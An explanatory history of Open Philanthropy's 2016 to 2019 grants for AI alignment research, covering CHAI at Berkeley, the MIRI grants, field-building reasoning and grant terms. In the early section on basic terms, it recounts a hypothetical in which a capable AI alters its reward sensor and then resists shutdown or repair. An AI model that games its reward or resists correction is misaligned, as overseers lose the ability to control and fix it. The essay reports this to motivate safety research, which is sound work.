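# Open Philanthropy's early grants to university AI alignment research, 2016 to 2019

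## The funder, the field and Stuart Russell before 2016

In August 2016 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Over the next three years it also funded professors and students at Montreal, Stanford and Berkeley. The money was for AI safety, research meant to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. In 2015 few specialists in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, worked on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy wanted more of them to do so.

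### Basic terms

Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making systems reliably do what people intend. Even a very competent system can fail at this if its designers gave it the wrong goal. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, reports that Russell compares this failure to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for.

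Much of the worry concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. The AI company DeepMind used this method to build a program that learned to play Atari video games, with the game score as the reward. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2016 post, Holden Karnofsky, who set Open Philanthropy's strategy, described how a capable enough system outside a game could alter the sensor that reports its reward so that it always showed the maximum, then try to stop anyone from switching the system off or repairing the sensor. This would be a correct solution to the mathematical problem the designers had set. Tests might not reveal the risk, since the system would need considerable skill and access to the world to discover this strategy.

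In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes someone's behavior and infers the goal that best explains it. A household robot that saw a person make coffee every morning would infer that coffee matters to that person. This is one kind of reward learning, in which a machine uses people's behavior or feedback to learn what they want, instead of starting with a fixed goal.

Open Philanthropy also used its own term, transformative AI, for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of its arrival within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He called that view only moderately robust. It drew heavily on long conversations with his friends Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all young researchers. Some better-known people in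 the field, including Andrew Ng, thought the question premature. Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them. In 2011 GiveWell opened a research arm, GiveWell Labs, that could consider any kind of giving. Its partners were Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the founders of the foundation Good Ventures. Moskovitz had made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became a separate company in June 2017 (Karnofsky, 2017, *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*). Karnofsky left in April 2024. In November 2025 the organization renamed itself Coefficient Giving because it had begun to work with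 many donors. For most of its history it had operated mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, according to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

That relationship explains the phrase "recommended a grant". Open Philanthropy employed the people who chose the grants but did not hold the money. Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far* described the arrangement when AI grants began. Good Ventures had usually paid the earliest grants on GiveWell's recommendation. From mid-2015 most of the money came from a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity whose donor advises on how to spend it, though the charity has the final say in law. In practice, Open Philanthropy and others spoke of grants it had "made".

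One staff member, the grant investigator, did most of the work on each grant. The investigator first asked basic questions, such as what the money would buy and who else might pay, and then needed colleagues' approval before telling the applicant that Open Philanthropy had "strong interest". This rule was meant to keep applicants from spending weeks on a proposal that had no chance. After the two sides settled the details, senior staff approved the grant.

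Open Philanthropy seldom asked for a long application. It wrote its own case for a grant and published it, often including its doubts. These write-ups are unusually helpful to anyone studying the grants, but they mean that much of the evidence comes from the funder, and grantees sometimes read the drafts before publication. By March 2017, Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant, and the smaller ones tend to be less well documented.

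AI grants were a modest part of Open Philanthropy's work. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, its staff expected to keep recommending $100 million or more a year across all causes.

### The field in 2015

Open Philanthropy's 2015 survey *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* listed five organizations working on risks from AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did mathematical research, took in about $1.24 million in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had a budget of about $1 million. The other three were too new to have published figures: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Boston, and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence.

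Very few of the people working on these risks had real experience in machine learning. MIRI's research drew more on formal logic and philosophy than most work in machine learning did. A year later Karnofsky still saw little overlap between the safety organizations and mainstream AI research. That spring his staff had asked 35 AI researchers to talk, deliberately including likely critics, and 25 had agreed. Most of the 25 had not spent much time on the risks. They were friendlier than he expected, although a few prominent researchers he thought were skeptics had declined to talk.

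Russell had already offered reasons for the lack of interest, which GiveWell recorded in *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). He said that the subject sounded like science fiction, that AI researchers tended to take it as an attack on their field, and that they had more immediate problems to work on. The main reason, he thought, was that they had no technical framework for studying the risk rigorously. He suggested bringing about a dozen researchers together for a week or two to start developing one. Publishing the framework and getting some useful results would then take a few years, after which government agencies such as the National Science Foundation might pay for a full program. He thought government money before that point was conceivable but unlikely, so the first few years would probably need another funder.

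Karnofsky had also been a doubter. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written for Open Philanthropy in 2016, he recalled publishing a long critique of MIRI in 2012. He had assumed that experts must have good replies to MIRI's arguments, since so few endorsed them. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people in machine learning, he came to suspect that most had never engaged with the subject. The reception of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on AI risk by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, strengthened that suspicion, as did the fact that Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that alignment was a real problem.

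Daniel Dewey, who became Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, had worked at two small safety organizations, the Future of Humanity Institute and FLI, and had been a research associate at a third, MIRI. Open Philanthropy contracted him in 2015 to map the field, and in 2016 he took on the cause full-time. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) divided the risks into misalignment risks, meaning that AI systems might not reliably do what people want, and strategic risks, which depend on how governments and other powerful actors respond to advanced AI. The university grants were mostly about misalignment.

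### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft later signed an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million for a research program. Open Philanthropy regarded the grants from the resulting competition as the first set openly aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety.

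FLI planned to award about $6 million in this first round, but some 300 applicants asked for around $100 million. Howie Lempel, then an Open Philanthropy program officer, read the proposals with Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy and sat on the review panel. They concluded that FLI would have to turn away promising work, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. That summer, FLI announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched* that 37 teams would share about $7 million. Their projects ranged from autonomous weapons to the economics of automation, and three dealt with learning human preferences from behavior.

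In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cutoff before it offered money. Six of those eight had gone fairly well in their first year. FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops from the whole round, but Open Philanthropy thought its money had probably added little to those totals, since the round would have gone ahead anyway.

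The review also found some problems. Many projects ran for three years on an average of around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. FLI had told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance, and several applicants wondered whether such a small grant was worth the paperwork. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, possibly for this reason. Few of the funded projects were in deep learning, the most active area of AI at the time. Open Philanthropy had also grown more worried about researchers describing their existing work as safety research and carrying on as before, which is hard for a funder to detect from a proposal.

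Two of the winners matter for what came later. Russell received $342,727 for a value alignment project centered on a version of inverse reinforcement learning in which a person and a machine cooperate. The project also covered how a machine should allow for human limitations. For example, the fact that people have not yet cured cancer does not show that they don't care about it. Percy Liang, an assistant professor at Stanford, received $255,160. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, describes his plan to build learning systems that cope with conditions unlike their training data and detect when their assumptions have failed. One early paper from the project showed how a system could, under certain assumptions about the data, either answer correctly or decline to answer. Liang wrote another with Steinhardt, the Open Philanthropy adviser.

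By the time Open Philanthropy funded Russell and Liang directly, both had already been through a grant competition it had helped pay for. Bart Selman of Cornell and Michael Wellman of Michigan, two of Russell's partners in the new center, had won grants in the same round.

### How a grant pays for PhD students

Professors of computer science do much of their research through their students. A typical lab has several PhD students, who stay for five or six years, and perhaps a few postdocs, who have finished a PhD and stay for two or three. In American departments, fellowships or teaching jobs cover some students' tuition and living stipends. Professors hire the other students as research assistants and pay them from grants, and those students work on whatever the grant is for.

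Universities take a share of most grants to pay for buildings and administration, which they call overhead or indirect costs. On federal grants, the rate at a large research university is often above 50 percent of direct costs. If a university adds 50 percent, a $100,000 grant leaves about $67,000 for research. At 15 percent, it leaves about $87,000. FLI capped overhead at 15 percent, and some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their institutions.

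The length of a grant also matters, because a professor who takes on a student needs some confidence about money several years ahead. FLI's three-year grants were formally a series of one-year grants because of the way FLI received its own funding. Open Philanthropy concluded from grantees' comments that true multi-year grants would make it easier to plan hires and get universities to approve them.

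Russell's FLI grant, spread over three years, was about $114,000 a year, which by Open Philanthropy's estimate would not quite pay for two students. The grant that launched CHAI was 16 times as large as the full FLI grant. Funding a professor is a convenient way for a funder to bring more people into a field, because the university selects and trains the students, and some of them go on to run their own labs. But the funder gives up much of its control, since the professor decides what everyone works on.

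### Russell before the center

Russell co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, calls the standard textbook for AI students. A large share of the people he hoped to persuade had learned AI from it.

Russell had been interested in the long-term effects of AI since at least the late 1990s, when he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away thinking that most of his colleagues did not want to discuss them. By early 2014 he was on the advisory board of the Cambridge center and was telling GiveWell that the case for waiting had weakened, because progress had sped up and the commercial incentives were so large. He expected advanced AI to bring enormous benefits, but thought reckless deployment would forfeit them, since the public would tolerate such systems, like nuclear power, only if they seemed safe.

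From then on he argued the point in public. In a talk that the Future of Life Institute (2015) posted, he called for "a fundamental reorientation of the field". He wrote for *Time* and *Scientific American*, and Kumar lists 19 talks and panels between November 2015 and June 2016, at venues including Davos, the physics laboratory CERN and the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Russell also knew Dewey, his future program officer. The two had published with Tegmark, FLI's president, while Dewey was still at Oxford.

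In spring 2016 Russell taught a graduate course at Berkeley, "Human-Compatible AI". About 20 PhD students from several disciplines and five undergraduates took it, and they kept meeting weekly afterward. The paper that introduced his cooperative version of inverse reinforcement learning also dates from this period, and FLI counted it among the results of its own grant. The name "Human-Compatible AI", an informal research group and the central idea therefore all existed before Open Philanthropy's money arrived. In August Russell told FLI that he now hoped to find "some excellent PhD students and postdocs" and start training them.

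## Why the funder backed senior academics

Two of Open Philanthropy's big early AI safety grants went to groups under well-known professors, Russell at Berkeley and the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. Open Philanthropy could have given most of its AI safety money to the small organizations that already worked on the subject, and it did fund some of them. Karnofsky had set out most of the reasoning for this choice in his May 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, three months before the Berkeley grant, and Dewey explained the practical side in his 2017 talk.

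### Karnofsky's case in May 2016

Open Philanthropy chose causes by their importance, neglectedness, and tractability (how much good extra work could do). Karnofsky thought AI risk was extremely important, although he assumed that people would take precautions and guessed that the overall chance of a disastrous accident was not high. He was confident only that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 1 percent. He thought the stakes were large enough to justify the work anyway.

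Karnofsky's argument that AI risk was neglected led him toward academics. The small organizations working on it had little overlap with mainstream machine learning, and most had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible. Karnofsky wanted leading machine learning researchers to take leading roles in the work, but he thought their profession gave them little incentive to do so. In the longer account of his change of mind, written for Open Philanthropy that September, he recalled that some AI researchers avoided the subject for fear of appearing unserious. He also didn't expect another large funder to step in. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, and government funders seemed to work under heavy constraints.

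Karnofsky also thought that a careless funder could do harm. Publicity about AI risk might lead to crude media coverage and then premature regulation, and researchers who opposed the regulation might turn against the whole subject. Promoting a line of research without support from leading researchers might also make people take all research on AI risk less seriously. If he was right, paying enthusiastic outsiders could be worse for the subject than doing nothing, and a funder needed the support of senior researchers from the start.

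He wanted senior academics' judgment as well as their support. He thought AI researchers were best able to judge which technical problems looked promising and which of their colleagues had impressive records. Open Philanthropy would not have joined the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition if nontechnical staff had picked the winners.

This is in tension with another of his views. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that no existing field had the relevant expertise on risks from advanced AI. In the longer account, he added that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom or the staff of the research nonprofit MIRI. The two positions are compatible if judging the quality of research is a separate skill from judging its importance. A good machine learning researcher can tell whether a paper is a serious advance, but has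 no special authority on whether it will matter for AI systems decades away. Open Philanthropy wanted to rely on the professors to judge the quality of research while keeping its own view of which problems mattered.

Tractability had long been his biggest doubt. He used to think that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that early technical work would be irrelevant. He now gave more weight to an early arrival, and conversations about open problems had persuaded him that there was plenty to do in any case. His examples included:

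- learning people's values from their behavior;
- stopping a reinforcement learning system from taking control of its own reward;
- detecting when a system's inputs no longer resemble its training data.

Work on such problems might lead to solutions, or only to results that later research could build on. It would also give newcomers something definite to work on, and Karnofsky doubted that a research community could grow without that.

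Finally, he argued that philanthropy was especially suited to steady, long-term support for growing fields, which meant choosing groups largely for their leaders and mission rather than for immediate results. Open Philanthropy already worked this way in immigration and macroeconomic policy. Even if the early research came to nothing, there might be more capable people working on AI risk when it mattered. He added that the strategy would work best if the people it supported were doing good and plausibly useful research in the meantime.

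These reasons are not specific to universities. Some leading researchers worked at companies, and Karnofsky listed academic centers alongside grant competitions, workshops, fellowships and support for individual researchers. His post better explains why Open Philanthropy wanted eminent people in machine learning than why it looked for them at universities.

### The conversations with researchers

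About three quarters of the 25 researchers who spoke to Karnofsky's team that spring were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs, and the rest were students and junior researchers. Most of those who had an opinion broadly supported the plans, and only a couple were highly skeptical. The staff were slightly more optimistic after these conversations.

These conversations are weak evidence of what the profession thought. Ten of the 35 that the team requested did not happen, and some likely critics were among those who declined. Those who did talk were discussing the plans of a foundation with money to give. Most had spent little time on the subject, so many were reacting to ideas that were fairly new to them. The conversations were often short, and because they were confidential, nobody outside can check the summary. They do support the narrower conclusion that Open Philanthropy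 could approach senior researchers without meeting the hostility it had feared, which mattered because its strategy depended on their cooperation.

### Dewey on how a field gets started

In the 2017 talk, Dewey compared two ways transformative AI might arrive. In one, it comes somewhat by surprise, and few people have spent their careers thinking about the consequences. In the other, professional fields have existed for some time and their members have been criticizing each other's work. He thought a good outcome was much more likely in the second case. Open Philanthropy's plan was therefore field-building, which means spending money to increase the number, quality and standing of people working on a subject.

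Dewey described the difficulty as one of "chickens and eggs". A student who wants to work on alignment needs a professor to supervise the work, and a professor needs interested students. Both need workshops to learn what others are doing, but professors and students organize the workshops. Each group has reason to wait for the other, and a funder can help by paying for students, professors and workshops at once.

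By then Open Philanthropy was supporting students mainly through their professors, and hoped to offer its own PhD fellowships that fall. It had also held a workshop for grantees and possible grantees. Dewey wanted to support workshops, such as Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, at the big machine learning conferences as well. Machine learning researchers publish mostly through conferences, so a workshop at one introduces a new topic to the people Open Philanthropy hoped to attract.

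Dewey said Open Philanthropy chose universities because the academic field of AI already included people with the right skills, who mostly needed money and a reason to change subject. AI strategy, the study of how governments and companies should respond to advanced AI, had no such starting point. Dewey could not identify an academic discipline whose members knew enough about both politics and machine learning, and he admitted that Open Philanthropy was not sure how to build a field of AI strategy.

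Dewey argued that building an academic field was among the best ways to prepare even for an early arrival of AI with roughly human abilities, because PhD students already had many of the necessary skills and could start soon. A major test for any grant was whether it would be useful if such AI arrived within about 20 years. He fixed the date at 2036, counting from the previous year's estimate, so that the deadline would not keep moving. A student who began a five- or six-year PhD in 2017 would finish in 2022 or 2023, more than a decade before then.

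Field growth also appealed because it could be measured. A funder cannot rerun the future to learn which grants prevent a disaster, but it can follow how a field grows and see which kinds of support seem to help. Dewey claimed only that growth gave Open Philanthropy something to track, not that it was certainly the right goal. The measure is less reliable when the funder is also paying for the growth, because the number of people who describe their work as AI safety will probably rise if there is money for it, whether or not the work makes AI any safer.

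### Lessons from other fields

Open Philanthropy also looked for historical evidence that this kind of spending works. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) examined several young fields, chosen partly because they resembled AI risk research as it looked in mid-2016 and partly because good sources existed. The study was unfinished when Open Philanthropy recommended the Berkeley grant, but it already influenced the decision. In its write-up of the grant, Open Philanthropy (2016) said its impression from the study so far was that new academic centers were a very common part of successful field-building.

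Muehlhauser's main conclusion was that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods, and that these often worked. For an academic field, the obvious methods are workshops, conferences, courses, fellowships, professorships, centers and calls for proposals.

Muehlhauser looked most closely at bioethics. In the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised ethical questions that most American doctors did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took them up. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, the first major institute in the field, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second at Georgetown in 1971. Within three years, the Georgetown institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. By the time courts and government commissions needed advice, the bioethicists had become the experts. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical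 schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84 percent required one in medical ethics or bioethics by 1984. Muehlhauser estimated that the early funders spent between $10 million and $20 million. He thought the field would have grown much more slowly without them, though he could not be sure, and he attributed part of the result to luck.

The history of law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal questions, is closer to what Open Philanthropy was attempting. Muehlhauser relied on the political scientist Steven Teles for this history. The legal scholar Henry Manne ran economics courses for law professors and judges and set up the first law school center on the subject. In the 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation began paying for similar programs at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, schools the foundation had not yet funded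 felt pressure to keep up, and Olin-funded programs followed at eight more schools between 1986 and 1989.

The failures of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology seemed to offer a warning. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for tiny machines that build things atom by atom. Advocates of both sought publicity before they had done much technical work, and spoke dismissively of the scientists in neighboring fields. Those scientists responded by shutting them out. According to one cryonics advocate, researchers who studied the effects of cold on living tissue changed their professional society's bylaws to exclude cryonicists and threatened to boycott a supplier of storage vessels. Karnofsky had a similar fear about machine learning researchers.

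Muehlhauser drew his conclusions cautiously. He had studied every case except bioethics fairly quickly, and he noted that doubts about whether cryonics and molecular nanotechnology were feasible might fully explain their slow growth. He also found candidate cases in collections of philanthropic case histories, which probably include few obscure failures, so his study cannot show how often the usual methods fail.

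The cases don't all favor insiders, either. The people who built bioethics came mostly from outside medicine, and many doctors resented them. That history supports funding academic centers, but it also supports letting newcomers take over a subject the established profession has neglected. MIRI could have claimed to be doing much the same for AI. The stronger argument for working with eminent computer scientists comes from law and economics, and from the quarrels over cryonics and nanotechnology.

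### Was the aim to "legitimize" AI safety?

Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded center at a major university, Berkeley, would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. This is a milder aim than legitimizing AI safety, since it implies that the work already had some place there. Open Philanthropy also said the center would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers in it, and might allow those already committed to spend more time on it and do better research.

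Still, reputation mattered a lot to Open Philanthropy. It noted that Russell had a good reputation throughout the field, and the forecast it recorded for the grant was partly about whether the center would earn a good reputation too. Its dealings with MIRI show that it also considered what its grants would signal to others. Years later, Open Philanthropy recommended $17,000 for a firm to publicize Russell's book *Human Compatible*. This was the kind of popular outreach that had caused trouble for cryonics, but by then the Berkeley center had been doing technical research for several years.

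It is therefore fair to say that Open Philanthropy wanted to "legitimize" alignment research, but respectability was not its main goal. Karnofsky and Dewey wanted more good researchers to work on alignment, and expected that more would once the subject no longer looked eccentric. They also wanted those researchers to criticize the existing ideas.

### The grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

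Open Philanthropy also funded research outside universities. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016) lists a $500,000 grant to MIRI in August 2016, the same month as the Berkeley grant. MIRI (2016) announced it as its largest grant to date. The grant came with an unusually blunt public assessment.

Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and reviewed them at length. All belonged to a program called agent foundations, which studies in mathematical terms how a highly reliable reasoning system should work. Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano took part in the review as technical advisers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student supplied outside reviews, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the program. The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive, although one paper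 received real praise. The advisers thought the results, taken together, were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They also agreed strongly that the program was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

The review also had limits. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they lacked the time for a long discussion of the ideas. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favored newer staff. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

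Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It still gave $500,000, because its verdict might be wrong and because MIRI had been among the first to describe the alignment problem in detail. It also valued having some researchers who were unusually pessimistic about standard approaches. Part of the money was to thank MIRI's senior staff for the time they had put into the review. The amount was close to what Open Philanthropy expected to give academics who were strong but not among the very strongest.

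Open Philanthropy's objections to MIRI help explain why it backed professors. MIRI had little contact with universities and very little practical experience of machine learning, while Open Philanthropy suspected that safety research worked best in close contact with the latest machine learning work. It also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. Russell could make a similar argument about badly specified goals without MIRI's reputation.

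A little over a year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announced a much larger grant to MIRI: $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of its budget. The main new evidence was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it skeptical, and it had become more confident only that MIRI's research had some real chance of being extremely valuable.

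| Grant | Total | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, August 2016 | $5,555,550 | five years | $1.11 million |
| MIRI, August 2016 | $500,000 | one year | $0.5 million |
| MIRI, October 2017 | $3,750,000 | three years | $1.25 million |

On these figures, MIRI's second grant paid slightly more per year than the grant that launched the Berkeley center. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, seeing the arguments for and against much as before. It was therefore willing to fund people outside universities whose work its own advisers doubted. But it changed the size of its commitment only because of the opinion of one admired machine learning researcher, which shows how much it relied on the established field even when funding outsiders.

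### Objections to the strategy

Karnofsky himself raised the concern that he and his colleagues might be in an echo chamber. The friends who had shaped his views on how soon transformative AI might arrive were also among the advisers who judged MIRI's papers. By September 2016 he was describing effective altruists as the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a natural peer group, for both criticism and collaboration. The conversations with skeptics were one response, and funding professors from outside the circle was another. But Open Philanthropy chose Russell partly because he shared its concerns more than any comparable academic it knew, so choosing him could not add much disagreement. Disagreement was more likely to come from his colleagues and students, and from conference reviewers with no stake in the idea.

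Later experience suggests that this outside scrutiny was worth having. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the field has largely moved out of universities, researchers and funders often share offices and friends, and much of the work appears on the community's own forums. The author argues that the field escaped slow academic procedures but gave up outside checks and the public trust that universities have. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, is Transformer's main funder and belongs to the circle the article criticizes.

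Another worry is that academics have to publish. A young researcher who needs a job has good reason to prefer a neat result about present-day systems to several years on a vague question about future ones. After the 2015 competition, Open Philanthropy already feared that some researchers would relabel their existing work as AI safety. Dewey hoped to prevent this by talking with professors and students at length before settling on a project, sometimes with the help of small planning grants. He was pleased with Open Philanthropy's workshop, where academics took up ideas close to their earlier research but approached them in a way more relevant to alignment. That may have been real progress, but a funder would see roughly the same thing if professors had found a new description for research they wanted to do anyway.

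MIRI had much less need to please academic reviewers, but this also made its research harder to evaluate. Open Philanthropy put great effort into assessing it and remained unsure what it was worth. Academic standards can pull researchers toward the wrong questions, but they make it easier for a funder to judge the quality of the answers. Funding both academic research and MIRI's work was a reasonable hedge.

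Universities are also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. By 2025, training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialized chips, far more than any computer science department had. Universities were at less of a disadvantage when Open Philanthropy chose to back senior academics, because a university lab could still train a language model of that period on a handful of chips.

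Dewey's answer, that PhD students could contribute soon, deals with part of this problem. It works well if transformative AI was 15 or 20 years away, but badly if it was five years away, because most of the new students would still have been finishing their degrees. Open Philanthropy had a different bet for the shorter timeline, a new partnership with OpenAI, which Dewey described in the same talk. Researchers there were already building the most advanced systems they could.

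## The grants and their terms, 2016 to 2019

### The launch of CHAI

The $5,555,550 grant that launched CHAI covered five years. Russell led the center with seven other professors as co-investigators or collaborators. Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths were his colleagues at Berkeley. The other four taught computer science, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan.

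Open Philanthropy listed four topics that the center might work on:

- learning what people value from several kinds of evidence, such as text and video, for example by inverse reinforcement learning;
- goals that depend on things a machine can only partly observe and people can only partly define, such as "health" and "death";
- the structure of human values, allowing for people's inconsistency and limited powers of reasoning;
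- conceptual questions, such as what an ideal value system would look like, how to weigh one person's interests against another's, and whether values stay stable over time.

All four are mainly about working out what people want. Open Philanthropy's later grants to Stanford dealt more with whether a trained system will behave as intended in conditions it has not encountered before.

Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant averaged $1.11 million a year, so he would need other money to carry out the whole plan, even in the first year. He had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. Most of this was already committed or soon would be.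 Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a center of this kind without substantial new funding.

Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, because the competition was stiff and it did not expect a decision until at least a few months after the final deadline in January 2017. It knew of no other funder likely to give the center a large sum soon, and it thought a long commitment would help Russell recruit.

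Open Philanthropy chose Russell because its strategy was to back eminent academics, and it also thought he was good at explaining his ideas. They had discussed support for his work several times before 2016. After Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority that year, they began discussing a new center. Open Philanthropy mentions no rival proposals in its account of the process.

### The 50 percent forecast

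Open Philanthropy had begun to attach numerical forecasts to its grants so it could check its judgment later. For CHAI, it gave a 50 percent chance that two years later the center would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation in the field that at least one of Open Philanthropy's relevant technical advisers considered reasonably good. The spending target was almost $900,000 above the grant's yearly average, so meeting it depended partly on other funders. The reputation condition was easier to meet because it required only one favorable adviser.

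The forecast was probably wrong about spending. CHAI spent about $1.45 million in 2018, the year the forecast came due, and $2 million in 2019. It does not seem to have been short of money, since late in 2019 it had about $4.65 million in cash and pledges, enough for more than two years of spending. CHAI's figures may not include everything partner organizations spent on its behalf. But Open Philanthropy had given CHAI's main partner only $403,890 by then, and adding all of that to the 2018 figure would still leave it below $2 million.

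Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published its own verdict. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, explains that grant investigators usually score their own forecasts when a grant comes up for renewal, which for CHAI was around the end of 2020. Prieto acknowledges that this could lead them to resolve ambiguous cases in their own favor, and the phrase "a reasonably good reputation" is ambiguous.

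By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had scored 743 forecasts as true or false, across all the causes it funded. Prieto found the forecasts reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events given a 60 percent chance happened about 60 percent of the time. The main exception was forecasts made with more than 90 percent confidence, which came true only slightly more than half the time.

Prieto also calculated a Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)² across all forecasts, where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and Open Philanthropy's was 0.217. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so the CHAI forecast could not have revealed much about anyone's foresight. It is more useful as a record of how uncertain the staff were when they recommended more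 than $5.5 million for a center they thought was as likely as not to miss a fairly modest target.

### Renewals, and money through a partner

Open Philanthropy's later decisions are better evidence of what it thought of CHAI. In November 2019 it added $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. It renewed its main grant in January 2021. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists the renewal at $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.39 million a year, more than twice the annual average under the first grant. The increase was meant to let CHAI expand its research and student training.

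This was the largest of the grants to CHAI, and Open Philanthropy published only a few sentences about it. Open Philanthropy named the investigator, Nick Beckstead, but gave no assessment of the first five years and no forecast. Outsiders can see that it was satisfied enough to double its support, but not which results persuaded it.

The listed amount also changed in April 2024. According to the entry *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, CHAI had received just over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy by June 2022. Subtracting the two earlier grants leaves about $11.4 million for the renewal, so the change probably added between $500,000 and $600,000. The entry also lists two much smaller funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (just under $780,000) and Effective Altruism Funds (just over $120,000). Open Philanthropy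 had supplied about 95 percent of the total from these three funders.

More money reached CHAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit outside the university. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* notes that universities often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help. BERI could hire a contractor or part-time employee for the center instead, and it had already helped CHAI with its website and events. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $403,890 to do more of this work and to help pay its own core staff.

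Comments from professors and students about CHAI's needs persuaded Open Philanthropy that more engineering support would speed up the center's research. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers* records $250,000 in January 2019 for BERI to hire machine learning research engineers for CHAI. That November, Open Philanthropy gave BERI another $705,000, which covered one year of machine learning researchers and two years of other support for CHAI.

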